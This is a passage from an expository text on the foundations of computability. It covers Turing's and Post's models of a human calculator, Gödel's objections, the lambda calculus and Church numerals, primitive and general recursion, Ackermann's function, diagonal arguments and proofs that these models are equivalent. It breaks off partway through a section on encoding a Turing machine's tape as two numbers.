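Turing then described a machine that does the calculator's work. It has one state for each state of mind and scans B squares at once. In each step it either changes one scanned symbol or stops scanning one square and scans another within distance L. Its state and the scanned symbols determine what it does next.

This machine needs only a finite table, because m states and s symbols give at most m × sᴮ combinations of a state and B scanned symbols. The addition has eight working states and eleven symbols (ten digits and the blank), which gives 8 × 11³ = 10,648 combinations. Many never occur, but one could write out a rule for each.

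An ordinary Turing machine scans only one square. Turing asserted that it can compute whatever the machine with bounds B and L computes, but he did not work out the construction. One way is to number the scanned squares from 1 to B and write these numbers on the tape as labels. A square that holds a 7 and is the second scanned square then holds the single symbol "7 with label 2". Two further labels mark the ends of the stretch of tape used so far. This requires at most s × 2ᴮ⁺² symbols, so the alphabet is still finite. The ordinary machine reproduces each operation in four stages:

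1. It walks from one end of the stretch to the other and stores the symbol at each label in its state.
2. It selects the rule that the original machine would follow for these symbols and its current state.
3. It walks to the square in question and changes the symbol there. If the rule moves a scanned square instead, it removes that square's label, counts off up to L squares from the old position or from another label, and writes the label again.
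4. It moves an end label outwards if necessary and walks back to the start.

Throughout, the ordinary machine only has to keep track of the original machine's state, at most B symbols, a few labels and a count no greater than L. These have finitely many combinations, so a finite table is enough. The walks get longer as the tape fills up, but the result is the same.

Walking back and forth also answers an objection that Turing raised himself, that a calculator might immediately recognise some distant squares because they carry a special mark. If the mark is a single symbol, Turing said, there can be only finitely many such squares, and we can add them to the observed ones. But recognising a mark made up of many symbols takes several steps. Readers of a mathematics paper can find Theorem 12 at a glance, but to find Theorem 157767733443477 they would have to compare two numerals digit by digit,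 perhaps ticking off the digits in pencil.

Turing called this "a fundamental point", because it shows that recognising a long mark is not a simple operation. An ordinary machine can do it in many steps. It ticks the first digit of one numeral, stores that digit in its state, moves to the other numeral, compares the digit with the first unticked one there, ticks that one and returns. It compares the two theorem numbers in fifteen such trips. Turing added that his argument still holds if someone regards other squares as immediately recognisable, as long as his machines can find those squares by some process.

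### From paper to tape

The logician Robin Gandy, a former student of Turing's, doubted that the step from two-dimensional paper to a tape was as obvious as Turing made it seem. Turing had said only that the use of two dimensions is "always avoidable" and that he thought readers would agree. The addition was easy to rearrange because it always has three rows, but in long multiplication the number of rows grows with the number of digits, so no fixed spacing works.

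No arrangement of an unlimited sheet's squares on a tape keeps all neighbouring squares within a fixed distance of each other. Suppose that neighbours on the sheet were never more than L squares apart on the tape. From any square of the sheet, one can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 squares in at most n moves up, down, left or right. On the tape, these would all have to lie within nL squares of the starting square, but only 2nL + 1 squares are that close. When n is at least L, the first number is larger, so the squares cannot all fit.

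A machine with a tape can still imitate work on a sheet if it keeps a list of the squares in use, each with its row number, column number and symbol. To look at the square above the current one, it adds 1 to the row number and searches the list for an entry with the new row number and the same column number, comparing digits as with the theorem numbers. If it finds none, it adds an entry for that square with a blank. Moving up one square therefore takes a long search on the tape, though it is a single operation on paper. Gandy was right that the step from sheet to tape needs an argument, but Turing's conclusion holds.

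### The note of instructions

States of mind are awkward in a mathematical argument, and Turing also gave a version of his argument without them. A person doing a calculation can always stop, forget all about it and continue later, but they must leave a written note explaining how to go on. Turing imagined someone so "desultory" that they never do more than one step at a sitting. Each note must then enable them to carry out one step and write the next note.

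In the addition, a note might read "Carry 1. Move the first observed square next", with pencil marks on the tape to show which squares those are. The note and the tape together determine the rest of the computation. Turing joined them into a single string of symbols, which he called the "state formula". He assumed that a logical axiom can express how each state formula determines the next, and concluded that a machine can write out the state formulas in order.

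People are hard to analyse, but Gurevich thinks Turing made it possible by ignoring what was in the human calculator's head and studying only what the calculator observably did.

With the note, the argument also no longer needs Turing's assumption that the number of states of mind is finite. It needs only a single fixed rule, expressible in finitely many symbols, for getting from each note to the next. Each note is finite, but Turing set no limit on its length, so the calculator could go through infinitely many different notes.

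### Post's worker

Post's model is almost identical to Turing's. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* received his paper in October 1936, and the editor added a note confirming that Post had written it without knowing Turing's paper. Epstein and Carnielli (1989), in *Turing and Post on Computability*, call the similarity surprising and point out that Post did know Church's work.

Post (1936), in *Finite Combinatory Processes*, described a worker who moves along an endless row of boxes. Each box is either empty or contains a single stroke. The worker can perform five "primitive acts":

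- mark an empty box
- erase the mark in a marked box
- move to the box on the right
- move to the box on the left
- determine whether the box is marked

The worker follows a finite list of numbered directions. A direction either orders one of the first four acts and names the direction to follow next, or orders the test and names one direction for "yes" and another for "no", or ends the work. Post represented a number n by marking the first n boxes to the right of a starting box. The following directions add 1 to any number:

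1. Move right, then follow direction 2.
2. If the box is marked, follow direction 1. If not, follow direction 3.
3. Mark the box, then follow direction 4.
4. Stop.

Post's numbered directions serve the same purpose as Turing's states. Turing combined reading, writing and moving in one rule, whereas Post made each a separate act. Turing also allowed any finite number of symbols, but this doesn't let his machines compute anything that Post's worker can't, because the worker can use a block of boxes to represent each symbol. Three boxes are enough to represent eight symbols.

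The two papers differ more in how they justify their lists. Post wanted his formulation to have "psychological fidelity", but he did not argue that his five acts cover everything a person can do. He planned "wider and wider formulations" and hoped to reduce each to the first. In a footnote, he suggested using several kinds of mark, or giving the worker perhaps two movable objects as pointers. These pointers resemble Turing's observed squares. Post also saw a difficulty with assuming an infinite row of boxes, and expected a final version to include directions for adding boxes as needed.

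Post regarded both Church's claim and his own claim that his first formulation was enough as working hypotheses. He thought his own would become a "natural law" about the "mathematicizing power of Homo Sapiens" if his programme succeeded. Turing worked in the opposite direction, starting from a wide formulation, a calculator with any finite bounds B and L, and reducing it to a simple machine.

### Why Church and Gödel preferred Turing's analysis

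Church had also argued from the steps of a calculation. In one version of his argument, a function is effectively calculable if one can derive each of its values in a formal logic. Church assumed that every step of such a derivation is recursive, and it follows that the function is recursive. Shagrir, in *Effective Computation by Humans and Machines*, objects that Church gave no reason for this assumption, which makes the argument look circular. A formal logic with non-recursive steps is hard to imagine, but that does not prove that there is none.

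Turing did not need to assume that the steps are computable. If a step depends only on the calculator's state of mind and a bounded number of symbols, it has finitely many cases, so a table can list them all. A reader who accepts the bounds needs no general idea of what "computable" means to see that a machine can carry out the step.

Church acknowledged the advantage of Turing's definition in a 1937 review of Turing's paper, writing that it makes the identification with effectiveness "evident immediately". He added that a human calculator with pencil, paper and explicit instructions can be regarded as a kind of Turing machine. In 1935, according to a letter from Church, Gödel considered Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Gödel seems to have accepted the thesis only after seeing Turing's version, which he later called correct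 "beyond any doubt". Turing said only that his definition was "possibly more convincing". Since Church's and Turing's definitions cover the same functions, the analysis behind Turing's definition must have persuaded Gödel.

### Gödel's objection

Gödel nevertheless came to think that Turing's analysis contained a mistake. In a short note in 1972, he objected that Turing had overlooked that the mind "is not static, but constantly developing". As people work with abstract terms, they understand them more precisely and grasp new ones. The number of distinguishable states of mind may be finite at every stage but still grow without limit as someone applies a procedure. Gödel suggested that there might be systematic ways to bring about this development, and that these could be part of the procedure itself. *Turing's philosophical error?* (Hodges, 1998) discusses what Gödel may have meant by the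 note. Gurevich interprets him as suggesting that gifted mathematicians might be able to carry out a sophisticated decision procedure for first-order logic.

Kleene replied to Gödel in 1988 that an algorithm is a procedure that one mathematician can describe completely to another before anyone applies it. Boker and Dershowitz, who quote the exchange, call this the common response. Kleene asked how anyone could explain, in a "finite interview", a procedure that depends on more mental states than the finitely many that exist by the end of the interview.

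A defender of Gödel could reply that the description might include instructions for developing new states of mind. If those instructions are exact enough to follow by rote, the calculator can write down each new state in a note, and Turing's second version of the argument applies even if the number of notes is unlimited. If they amount to "think until you understand the problem better", they require insight, so the procedure is not an effective method. Neither case yields an effective method that a Turing machine cannot carry out.

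The objection has more force against the claim that "mental procedures cannot go beyond mechanical procedures", which Gödel thought Turing's argument was supposed to show. In 1936 Turing asked only which processes can occur in computing a number. As Boker and Dershowitz note, mathematical reasoning in general need not be confined to a finite number of states of mind. The Church-Turing thesis could therefore be true even if Gödel was right that mathematicians can do things no machine can do. Gödel did not claim to have proved that they can, and he recognised that his incompleteness theorem alone does not show that the mind surpasses every machine.

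### Do the limits come from people or from methods?

Most of Turing's reasons appeal to human eyesight and memory. Gandy wrote that the requirement that each action depend on a bounded part of the record "was based on a human limitation", and Shagrir likewise traces the restrictions to people's senses and memory. The argument works for limits of any finite size, so the thesis doesn't depend on how large they happen to be in humans. Someone who could take in a million squares at a glance would have a larger bound B, and the same construction would turn their work into that of an ordinary Turing machine.

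Kleene's reply shows that a method which one can explain completely in advance cannot depend on an unlimited supply of unexplained states of mind, but it does not show that the calculator can see only a limited number of squares at once. For example, "If these two numerals are the same, write 1" is a short and exact instruction, although it applies to numerals of any length. A being that could compare any two numerals at a glance could follow it in one step. This ability alone would not let the being compute anything that a Turing machine cannot, since a Turing machine can compare numerals too.

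The instruction "If this formula is provable, write 1" is not an elementary operation, because people cannot see whether a formula is provable without insight or further work. A being that could see this at a glance for any formula would follow the instruction as easily as we read a digit, and would have an answer to Hilbert's question. The instruction is as short as an elementary one, and nothing in its wording excludes such a being.

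The bound on what the calculator can observe therefore rests on a fact about people. This is acceptable in an argument about effective methods, because an effective method is by definition one that a human being can carry out, but it means the argument doesn't automatically extend to other kinds of calculator. Israel (2002), in *Reflections on Godel's and Gandy's Reflections on Turing's Thesis*, discusses Gödel and Gandy together because both raised the possibility of procedures that do not break down into Turing's basic steps. Gödel was thinking of minds, and Gandy of machines that act in many places at once. For these machines, Gandy replaced Turing's human limitation with a physical one, the finite speed at which signals travel.

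## How can substitution or recursion replace a machine?

Church's 1936 proposal used the lambda calculus and the recursive functions, two systems that have no tape and no states, whereas Turing's started from a person calculating on paper. Both systems define the same functions as Turing machines, but it took several years to find out how much they could do.

### Substitution as the only step

Church devised the lambda notation to remove an ambiguity. *Origins of Recursive Function Theory* (Kleene, 1981) illustrates it with the expression x⁴ + 3x² + 2. In "x⁴ + 3x² + 2 is not less than 2", the expression stands for a number, whatever x may be. In "x⁴ + 3x² + 2 is an even function", meaning that x and −x always give the same value, it stands for the function. Church wrote λx.(x⁴ + 3x² + 2) for the function itself. Applying this function to 2 means dropping the λx and replacing x with 2, which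 gives 2⁴ + 3 · 2² + 2 = 30.

The pure lambda calculus keeps this notation and leaves out the arithmetic. Its expressions, which logicians call terms, come in three forms:

- a variable, such as x or y
- an abstraction λx.M, which is the function that takes x to M, where M is any term
- an application M N, which is the term M applied to the term N

In the lambda calculus, every term stands for a function, and functions take other functions as arguments. Each function takes only one argument at a time, but a chain of them can do the work of a function with several arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* gives the example of a function that computes the hypotenuse of a right triangle from its two shorter sides. Applying it to 3 yields a new function that keeps 3 as one side and takes the other as its argument. Applying that function to 4 yields 5. In general,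 f a b means that f is applied to a, and the result is applied to b.

Each computing step, called a reduction, takes a term of the form (λx.M) N, either the whole term or a part of it, and replaces it with M, with N substituted for x throughout. The computation ends when no part of the term has this form, and the term is then said to be in normal form. In this model, the program, its input and each configuration are all terms. To run F on N, one writes the term F N and reduces it.

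Substitution must keep different variables with the same name distinct. In (λx.λy.x y) y, the last y comes from outside and is unrelated to the y after the second λ. Substituting it for x directly would give λy.y y, a function that applies its argument to itself, but the result should be a function that applies the outside y to its argument. To get it, one first renames the inner variable, turning λy.x y into λz.x z, and then substitutes, which gives λz.y z. The renaming is harmless because λy.x y and λz.x z are the same function.

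### Numbers as repetition

The calculus has no numbers of its own, so Church represented each number by a function that repeats another function that many times:

- 1 is λf.λx.f x
- 2 is λf.λx.f (f x)
- 3 is λf.λx.f (f (f x))

These terms are called Church numerals. The successor function, which adds 1, is S = λn.λf.λx.f (n f x). Given a numeral n, it returns a numeral that applies f to x n times and then once more. The following table shows how "successor of 2" reduces to 3. The numeral 2 is written with g and y to keep its variables distinct from those of S.

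| Term | Next step |
|---|---|
| (λn.λf.λx.f (n f x)) (λg.λy.g (g y)) | put the numeral 2 for n |
| λf.λx.f ((λg.λy.g (g y)) f x) | put f for g |
| λf.λx.f ((λy.f (f y)) x) | put x for y |
| λf.λx.f (f (f x)) | none, since this is the numeral 3 |

The numeral n applies a function n times, so to add n to m, one uses n to apply the successor function S to m. The term for addition is λm.λn.n S m. With 2 for m and 3 for n, it reduces to S (S (S 2)), and then to 5.

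Subtracting 1 is much harder. A numeral can only repeat a function, and it isn't obvious how repeating anything n times could produce one repetition fewer. Kleene needed this predecessor function in 1932 for his doctoral thesis, to prove in Church's system that two numbers with the same successor are equal. The solution came to him in a dentist's office. He represented three numbers by a single term and defined a function that turns the triple (a, b, c) into (b, c, c + 1). Starting from (1, 1, 1), repeated application gives

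(1, 1, 2), (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4), (3, 4, 5) and so on.

After n applications, the first number in the triple is n − 1, except when n is 1. It is then 1, because Church's numbers began at 1 and the predecessor of 1 needed a value. The last step is to discard the other two numbers. Kleene's term for a triple (a, b, c) is λf.λg.λh.λx followed by a applications of f, b of g and c of h. Substituting the identity function λy.y for both g and h removes their applications and leaves the numeral for a.

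When Kleene brought this to Church, Church said he had just about convinced himself that no term for the predecessor existed. According to Kleene, the discovery made them ask which functions have a term in the lambda calculus. They called a function lambda-definable if some term F, applied to the numeral for any number n, reduces to the numeral for the function's value at n. Over the following months, Kleene and Church kept thinking of functions that a person could calculate, and Kleene kept finding terms for them.

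### Repetition without a limit

A numeral repeats a function a fixed number of times, but some calculations must continue until a condition holds. The lambda calculus can do this because a term can be applied to itself. The simplest case is (λx.x x) (λx.x x). Substituting the second half for x in x x gives the same term, so its reduction never ends.

For any term F, let W be the term (λx.F (x x)) (λx.F (x x)). One reduction turns W into F W. Since W and F W have the same meaning, W is called a fixed point of F. Applying the term λf.(λx.f (x x)) (λx.f (x x)) to any F produces W.

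Suppose we want the smallest n whose square is at least 10. Let F be a function of two arguments, r and n, that returns n if n² is at least 10, and otherwise returns r applied to n + 1. Here r stands for the rest of the search. Let W be a term that reduces to F W, so that W 1 reduces to F W 1. Because 1² is less than 10, this reduces to W 2, then W 3, then W 4, which returns 4. Each round creates the copy of W that the next round uses, so the number of rounds has no limit set in advance.

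The search also needs a way to choose between two cases, which Kleene found during a concert at Princeton in the spring of 1932. For any two terms A and B with the same free variables (those not bound by a λ), he could build a term L such that L 1 reduces to A and L 2 reduces to B. He then built a search term of his own and named it 𝔓, for "perpetual motion", because it runs forever if no number passes the test. By July 1935 he had the general result, which he called "circular definition". If an equation defines a function in terms of itself, and the rest of the equation can be expressed in the calculus, then some term satisfies the equation.

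### Why the order of reduction does not matter

A Turing machine's table leaves no choice about the next step, but a term often has several parts that one could reduce. In (λx.x x) ((λy.y) z), one can start with the outer function, which copies its argument:

(λx.x x) ((λy.y) z) → ((λy.y) z) ((λy.y) z) → z ((λy.y) z) → z z

Or one can simplify the argument before copying it:

(λx.x x) ((λy.y) z) → (λx.x x) z → z z

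The second route is shorter, but both end in z z. If different routes could end in different numerals, a term would not define a function.

Church and another of his students, J. Barkley Rosser, proved in 1936 that this cannot happen. Their theorem states that if a term reduces to B by one series of steps and to C by another, then B and C both reduce to some term D. This property is called confluence. If B and C are in normal form, only their variable names can still change, so both must already be D. A term therefore has at most one normal form.

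To see why confluence holds, imagine two people who start from the same term and reduce different parts of it. If the parts lie side by side, each person can do the other's step next, and they reach the same term. If one part lies inside the argument of the other, the person who did the outer reduction may now have several copies of the inner part, as in the first route above, and must reduce all of them to catch up. This complicates the proof for longer series of steps. One solution is to count reducing any collection of parts already present in a term as one large step. After one large step each, two people can always reach the same term with one more large step each. Repeating this argument shows that two longer series of steps can also be extended to a common term.

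Confluence does not guarantee that every series of reductions ends. In Church's original calculus, λx.M counts as a term only if x occurs in M, so a function always uses its argument and cannot discard a part that would reduce forever. Then, if a term has a normal form, every series of reductions eventually reaches it. Today's calculus drops this condition, partly to allow λf.λx.x as the numeral for 0. It therefore also allows λx.z, which ignores its argument. If the argument is (λx.x x) (λx.x x), which reduces forever, reducing the outer function gives z at once, but repeatedly reducing the argument never finishes. Always choosing the leftmost reducible part finds the normal form whenever there is one.

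Church had designed the lambda calculus as part of a larger system of logic, and Kleene recalls that at first they trusted that results were unique because the terms had a clear interpretation in that system. In 1934 Kleene and Rosser showed that the full system was inconsistent, so every sentence could be proved in it. Kleene rewrote his thesis and based the theory of lambda-definable functions on the Church-Rosser theorem instead, which does not depend on the rest of the logic.

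### Primitive recursion

The other system works directly with natural numbers. Its starting functions are zero, the successor function and the projections, each of which simply returns one of its arguments. Composition feeds the values of some functions into another. Primitive recursion defines a new function h from two functions f and g that are already available:

h(x, 0) = f(x)

h(x, y + 1) = g(x, y, h(x, y))

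The first equation gives the value at 0, and the second shows how to get each later value from the one before. The equations x + 0 = x and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1 define addition in terms of the successor function. Similarly, x · 0 = 0 and x · (y + 1) = x · y + x define multiplication in terms of addition. To calculate 3 · 2, one works down to 3 · 0 and back up: 3 · 2 = 3 · 1 + 3 = (3 · 0 + 3) + 3 = 6. The argument y fixes the number of rounds before the calculation starts, so it always ends.

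A function is primitive recursive if it can be built from the starting functions by composition and primitive recursion. The logician Thoralf Skolem developed much of elementary arithmetic with these functions in 1923, and Gödel defined them exactly in 1931, when he used them to prove his incompleteness theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* (2020), the primitive recursive functions include almost all functions on the natural numbers that occur in ordinary mathematics.

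Some of these functions are not obviously primitive recursive. Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it, but primitive recursion supplies only one earlier value. As with Kleene's triples, the solution is to define a function whose values are pairs of neighbouring Fibonacci numbers, each pair coded as a single number, so that one earlier value contains both numbers needed. The next prime after x can be found by a search with a limit calculated in advance, rather than an open-ended search, because that prime is at most x! + 1. Dividing x! + 1 by any number from 2 to x leaves the remainder 1, so any prime factor of x! + 1 is larger than x.

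### Ackermann's function

In the 1920s Hilbert nevertheless expected that some functions defined by more complicated recursions would not be primitive recursive. Ackermann published a proof for one such function in 1928. The Romanian mathematician Gabriel Sudan found another example, on infinite ordinal numbers, at about the same time. The version of Ackermann's function in common use today has two arguments and goes back to the Hungarian logician Rózsa Péter:

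A(0, n) = n + 1

A(m + 1, 0) = A(m, 1)

A(m + 1, n + 1) = A(m, A(m + 1, n))

To find A(2, 3), we first need the values for m = 1. The second equation gives A(1, 0) = A(0, 1) = 2, and by the third each later value is 1 more than the one before, so A(1, n) = n + 2. Then

A(2, 0) = A(1, 1) = 3

A(2, 1) = A(1, A(2, 0)) = A(1, 3) = 5

A(2, 2) = A(1, A(2, 1)) = A(1, 5) = 7

A(2, 3) = A(1, A(2, 2)) = A(1, 7) = 9.

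A(2, 3) is the result of starting from 1 and applying "add 2" four times. In general, A(m + 1, n) is the result of starting from 1 and applying the function for m a total of n + 1 times. This makes the values grow quickly.

| m | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 13 | 29 | 61 |
| 4 | 13 | 65,533 | 2 to the power 65,536, minus 3 | 2 to the power 2^65,536, minus 3 |

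An effective method can calculate every value in the table, however large. The top row is the successor function. If a person can calculate every value in one row, they can calculate every value in the next, because each takes only finitely many uses of the row above. Nobody could write out the last entry of the table in practice, but an effective method is defined without limits on time or paper.

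Each row is primitive recursive, since it repeats the row above, but the whole function is not primitive recursive because it outgrows every function that is. For each primitive recursive function f, there is a row m such that f(n) < A(m, n) for all n. The starting functions lie below one of the first few rows. Composing functions that lie below certain rows gives a function that lies below a row slightly further down. Primitive recursion also requires moving only a few rows down, because it repeats a function, just as each new row repeats the one above. A definition uses these operations only finitely often, so the function it defines lies below some fixed row.

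Suppose that A were primitive recursive. Then A(n, n) would be a primitive recursive function of n, and there would be some row m such that A(n, n) < A(m, n) for every n. Setting n = m gives A(m, m) < A(m, m), which is impossible.

### The diagonal argument

In 1934, Hilbert and Paul Bernays published a more general argument showing that adding Ackermann's function to the starting functions would still leave out some computable functions.

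A definition of a primitive recursive function is a finite string of symbols, and one can check mechanically whether a string is such a definition. By going through all strings in order, one can therefore list the primitive recursive functions of one argument as g₀, g₁, g₂ and so on. Define a new function δ by

δ(x) = gₓ(x) + 1.

Suppose the list begins with the functions 0, x + 1, 2x and x². Then δ adds 1 to each of the bold values on the diagonal of the following table.

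| Function | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g₀(x) = 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| g₁(x) = x + 1 | 1 | **2** | 3 | 4 |
| g₂(x) = 2x | 0 | 2 | **4** | 6 |
| g₃(x) = x² | 0 | 1 | 4 | **9** |
| δ(x) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |

The function δ differs from every gⱼ at j, so it is not on the list. Yet a person can calculate it. To find δ(7), they go through the strings until they reach the definition of g₇, calculate g₇(7) and add 1.

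The diagonal argument depends little on primitive recursion. It works for any class of total functions (functions with a value for every input) if one effective method lists their definitions and another calculates the functions from those definitions. No such class can therefore contain every total function that an effective method computes. Adding Ackermann's function or δ to the starting functions gives a larger class of the same kind, with its own diagonal function. In the 1930s Péter studied successive levels of stronger recursion, such as double and triple recursion, and the argument applies at every level.

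This argument fails, though it seems to rule out any thesis like Church's. When Church suggested that the lambda-definable functions are all the effectively calculable ones, Kleene tried to use the argument to disprove him. He soon saw that he couldn't, and "became overnight a supporter of the thesis". The recursive functions show the mistake most clearly, but they first need one more operation.

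### Unbounded search

That operation is unbounded search. Given a function f(x, y), it tries y = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and returns the first y for which f(x, y) = 0. Kleene later wrote this as μy, "the least y such that". For example, if f(n, y) = |n − y²|, it searches for a number whose square is n, and never ends if n is not a perfect square. The search therefore defines a partial function, although f is primitive recursive and therefore total.

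If f is partial, the search never gets past the first y for which f(x, y) has no value, even if a later y would have given 0. The operation must therefore be defined to have no value in that case. Let f(p, 0) be 0 if the Turing machine with description p halts on input p, and have no value otherwise, and let f(p, 1) always be 0. A person can calculate f wherever it has a value. An operation that skipped missing values and returned the least y with f(p, y) = 0 would give 0 if the machine halts and 1 if it does not. This small change in the definition would make the operation an oracle that solves the undecidable halting problem in one step.

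The partial recursive functions are those that can be built from the starting functions by composition, primitive recursion and unbounded search. The total ones are called recursive, and Ackermann's function is one of them. To calculate A(2, 3), one can write down a list of equations such as A(0, 1) = 2 and A(1, 0) = 2, each of which follows from the definition and earlier entries, until the list ends with A(2, 3) = 9. If lists are suitably encoded as numbers, a primitive recursive function can check whether a number represents a correct list that ends with a value for A(2, 3). Unbounded search finds the first such number, and another primitive recursive function extracts the value 9 from it.

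Kleene proved in 1936 that every recursive function can be computed with only one unbounded search, for the record of a completed calculation, using primitive recursive functions to check the record and read off the answer. Primitive recursion alone cannot replace this search, because a primitive recursive function cannot always supply a limit on the record's length in advance.

The diagonal argument can now be tried again, because the definitions of the partial recursive functions of one argument also form a list, φ₀, φ₁, φ₂ and so on. Let d(x) = φₓ(x) + 1. This function is partial recursive, so it is on the list as some φⱼ. The definition of d then requires that d(j) = φⱼ(j) + 1 = d(j) + 1. For a total function this would be a contradiction, but here it only shows that d(j) has no value. Calculating d(j) requires first calculating φⱼ(j), which is d(j) itself, so the calculation never reaches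 the step of adding 1.

The argument cannot be saved by removing from the list every function that is not total. No program can do this, for the same reason that no Turing machine can pick out the machines that print digits forever. If we instead let d(x) be 0 whenever φₓ(x) has no value, d is total and differs from every function on the list, so it is not recursive. But d is not a counterexample to the thesis, because calculating it would require a method for telling whether φₓ(x) has a value, which is a version of the halting problem.

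Church used a similar diagonal function to prove that no recursive function decides whether a given term of the lambda calculus has a normal form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and the Church-Turing Thesis* outlines the proof. All terms that have a normal form can be listed as A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on. Let E(n) be m + 1 if Aₙ applied to n reduces to the numeral for a number m, and 1 if it does not reduce to a numeral. If a recursive function could decide which terms have a normal form, E would be recursive, and hence lambda-definable by some term e. Church showed that e would have a normal form, so it would be on the list, say as Aₖ. But E(k) differs from whatever Aₖ gives for k, which contradicts the assumption that Aₖ defines E.

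### Gödel's rejection of lambda-definability

In his 1931 paper, Gödel called the primitive recursive functions simply "recursive". Péter added the word "primitive", and Kleene's use of it in 1936 made it standard. The operations that generate these functions are too few to produce every function a person can calculate by an effective method. This was already known in 1931, but it had taken a specially constructed function to show it. Nearly every function in ordinary number theory is primitive recursive, so those examples would have supported the false claim that the operations were enough.

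Kleene's growing collection of lambda-definable functions was evidence of the same sort. It was better evidence in one respect, because the diagonal argument does not refute Church's proposal. But this rules out only one way in which the lambda-definable functions could have left out a calculable function.

Gödel came to Princeton in the autumn of 1933, and Church put the proposal to him. Gödel rejected it before his Princeton lectures in the spring of 1934, and Church described the rejection in a letter to Kleene dated 29 November 1935. Boker and Dershowitz report from the same correspondence that Gödel suggested it might be possible instead to state axioms for the generally accepted properties of effective calculability, "and to do something on that basis".

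Gödel's dissatisfaction is understandable. Lambda notation began as a way of writing functions clearly, and nobody had derived its one computing step, substitution, from what people do when they calculate. Substitution is also not elementary in Turing's sense, because a single step can copy an argument of any length into any number of places, whereas a person with a pencil has to copy it symbol by symbol. Counting substitutions can therefore understate the number of elementary steps in a computation.

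Church replied that if Gödel would propose any definition that seemed "even partially satisfactory", he would prove that lambda-definability included it. In his lectures Gödel then presented a wider notion of recursion, based on a suggestion that the French logician Jacques Herbrand had made in a letter in 1931. It allows any finite system of equations from which one can derive exactly one value for each input, by two rules. One can put numerals for variables, and one can replace an expression by its value once that value has been derived. The equations

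φ(0) = 0, ψ(x) = φ(x) + 1, φ(x + 1) = ψ(x) + 1

define φ(x) = 2x in this way, with the help of a second function ψ. For example, φ(0) = 0 gives ψ(0) = 1, then φ(1) = 2, ψ(1) = 3 and φ(2) = 4. The three equations for Ackermann's function also qualify just as they stand.

No program can tell in general whether a system of equations determines a total function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as a drawback of the definition, but if a program could tell, the diagonal argument would show that the class omits a computable function. One could discard the unsuitable systems, list the rest, and define a function whose value at n is 1 more than the value of the nth listed function at n. This function would be total and computable, but it would differ from every function on the list.

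Gödel did not present the definition as a complete account of calculability. In 1965 he wrote to Martin Davis that when he gave the lectures he was "not at all convinced" that the definition covered all possible recursions. But Church and Kleene proved that it yields exactly the lambda-definable functions, which fulfilled Church's offer.

In *Step by Recursive Step*, Sieg (1997) asks why Church waited until April 1935 to publicly announce the thesis he had formulated in February or March 1934, and why he then stated it in terms of Gödel's recursive functions instead of his own lambda-definable ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gödel's doubts are the likely reason for the change of wording. Church may have hoped to win Gödel over by adopting his definition, but Gödel seems to have kept his reservations about both definitions until he read Turing.

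## How is it shown that two models compute the same functions?

Turing machines, lambda terms and recursive functions look very different, but proofs can show that they compute the same functions by working with their elementary operations. If programs in one model can reproduce every elementary operation of another, they can also reproduce every program built from those operations. The proofs therefore don't have to compare programs one by one, which would be impossible because each model has infinitely many.

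### Proof by simulation

To simulate model A in model B, one needs an encoding of A's configurations as B's and a translation of A's programs into B's. The main part of the proof shows that whenever A goes from a configuration c to a configuration c′ in one step, the translated program goes from the encoding of c to the encoding of c′ in finitely many steps. Repeating this reproduces a computation of any length. The translated program must also run forever whenever the original does, or the two would compute different partial functions.

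Forster (2021), in *Computability in Constructive Type Theory*, distinguishes two forms of this result. A compilation theorem shows that each program of A can be translated separately into a program of B. An interpretation theorem provides a single program of B that takes a description of any A-program as an extra input, as Turing's universal machine does. An interpreter can be turned into a compiler by fixing the extra input to the description of the program being translated. To build an interpreter from a compiler, one compiles the given program and runs the result on a universal program of B.

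If model B can simulate model A, then B computes everything A does, but A may not compute everything B does. A Turing machine can simulate any finite automaton, for example, but a finite automaton cannot simulate every Turing machine. To prove two models equivalent, each must be shown to simulate the other, either directly or through other models. If B simulates A, C simulates B, and A simulates C, then A also simulates B, by way of C. A circle of simulations therefore proves that all the models in it are equivalent. Nine models need only nine simulations, whereas simulating every model directly on every other would take 72. Adding a new model takes two more simulations, one of the new model by any member of the circle and one of any member by the new model.

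When a proof goes round a circle of models, each simulating the one before, the encodings become nested. A number may end up as a Turing machine's encoding of a lambda term that encodes the number. Forster therefore fixes one way of writing natural numbers in each model and compares the models only by which functions on numbers they compute.

### The circle of the 1930s

Turing (1937), in *Computability and λ-definability*, closed the first circle of this kind. It has three links:

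- Every lambda-definable function is Turing-computable (Turing).
- Every Turing-computable function is recursive (Turing).
- Every recursive function is lambda-definable (Kleene, 1936).

The circle also shows that two versions of the lambda calculus define the same functions. Church's original version does not let a function ignore its argument, but a modified version does. Any function definable in the original version is trivially definable in the modified one. The converse holds because Turing proved the first link for the modified version, and the circle leads from there back to the original.

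Seiller points out that the theorems of the 1930s do not quite fit together as stated. Turing represented a function f by a machine that prints f(0) ones, a zero, f(1) ones, a zero, and so on forever. This works only for total functions, because if f(3) had no value, the machine could never finish the block for 3 and go on to f(4). Kleene's numerals were also shifted by one, so that the numeral for 1 stood for 0. Both gaps are easy to close, the first by giving the machine one input at a time and the second by adding or subtracting 1. Turing acknowledged a larger omission, which was that he had made no attempt to give "a formal proof that this machine has the properties claimed for it".

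### A tape as two numbers

The middle link, from Turing machines to recursive functions, encodes the tape as numbers. Take a machine with two symbols, 0 and 1, where 0 is also the blank. Let s be the scanned digit. The digits to its left, read in the usual way, form a binary number L. The digits to its right, read backwards, form a binary number R, so the last digit of both numbers is the one next to the scanned square. Only finitely many squares hold a 1, so L and R are finite.

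When the machine moves right, the old scanned digit becomes the last digit of L. Doubling a binary number shifts its digits one place to the left and leaves room for it. The last digit of R becomes the scanned digit, and R loses that digit:

L′ = 2L + s

s′ = R mod 2

R′ = R div 2

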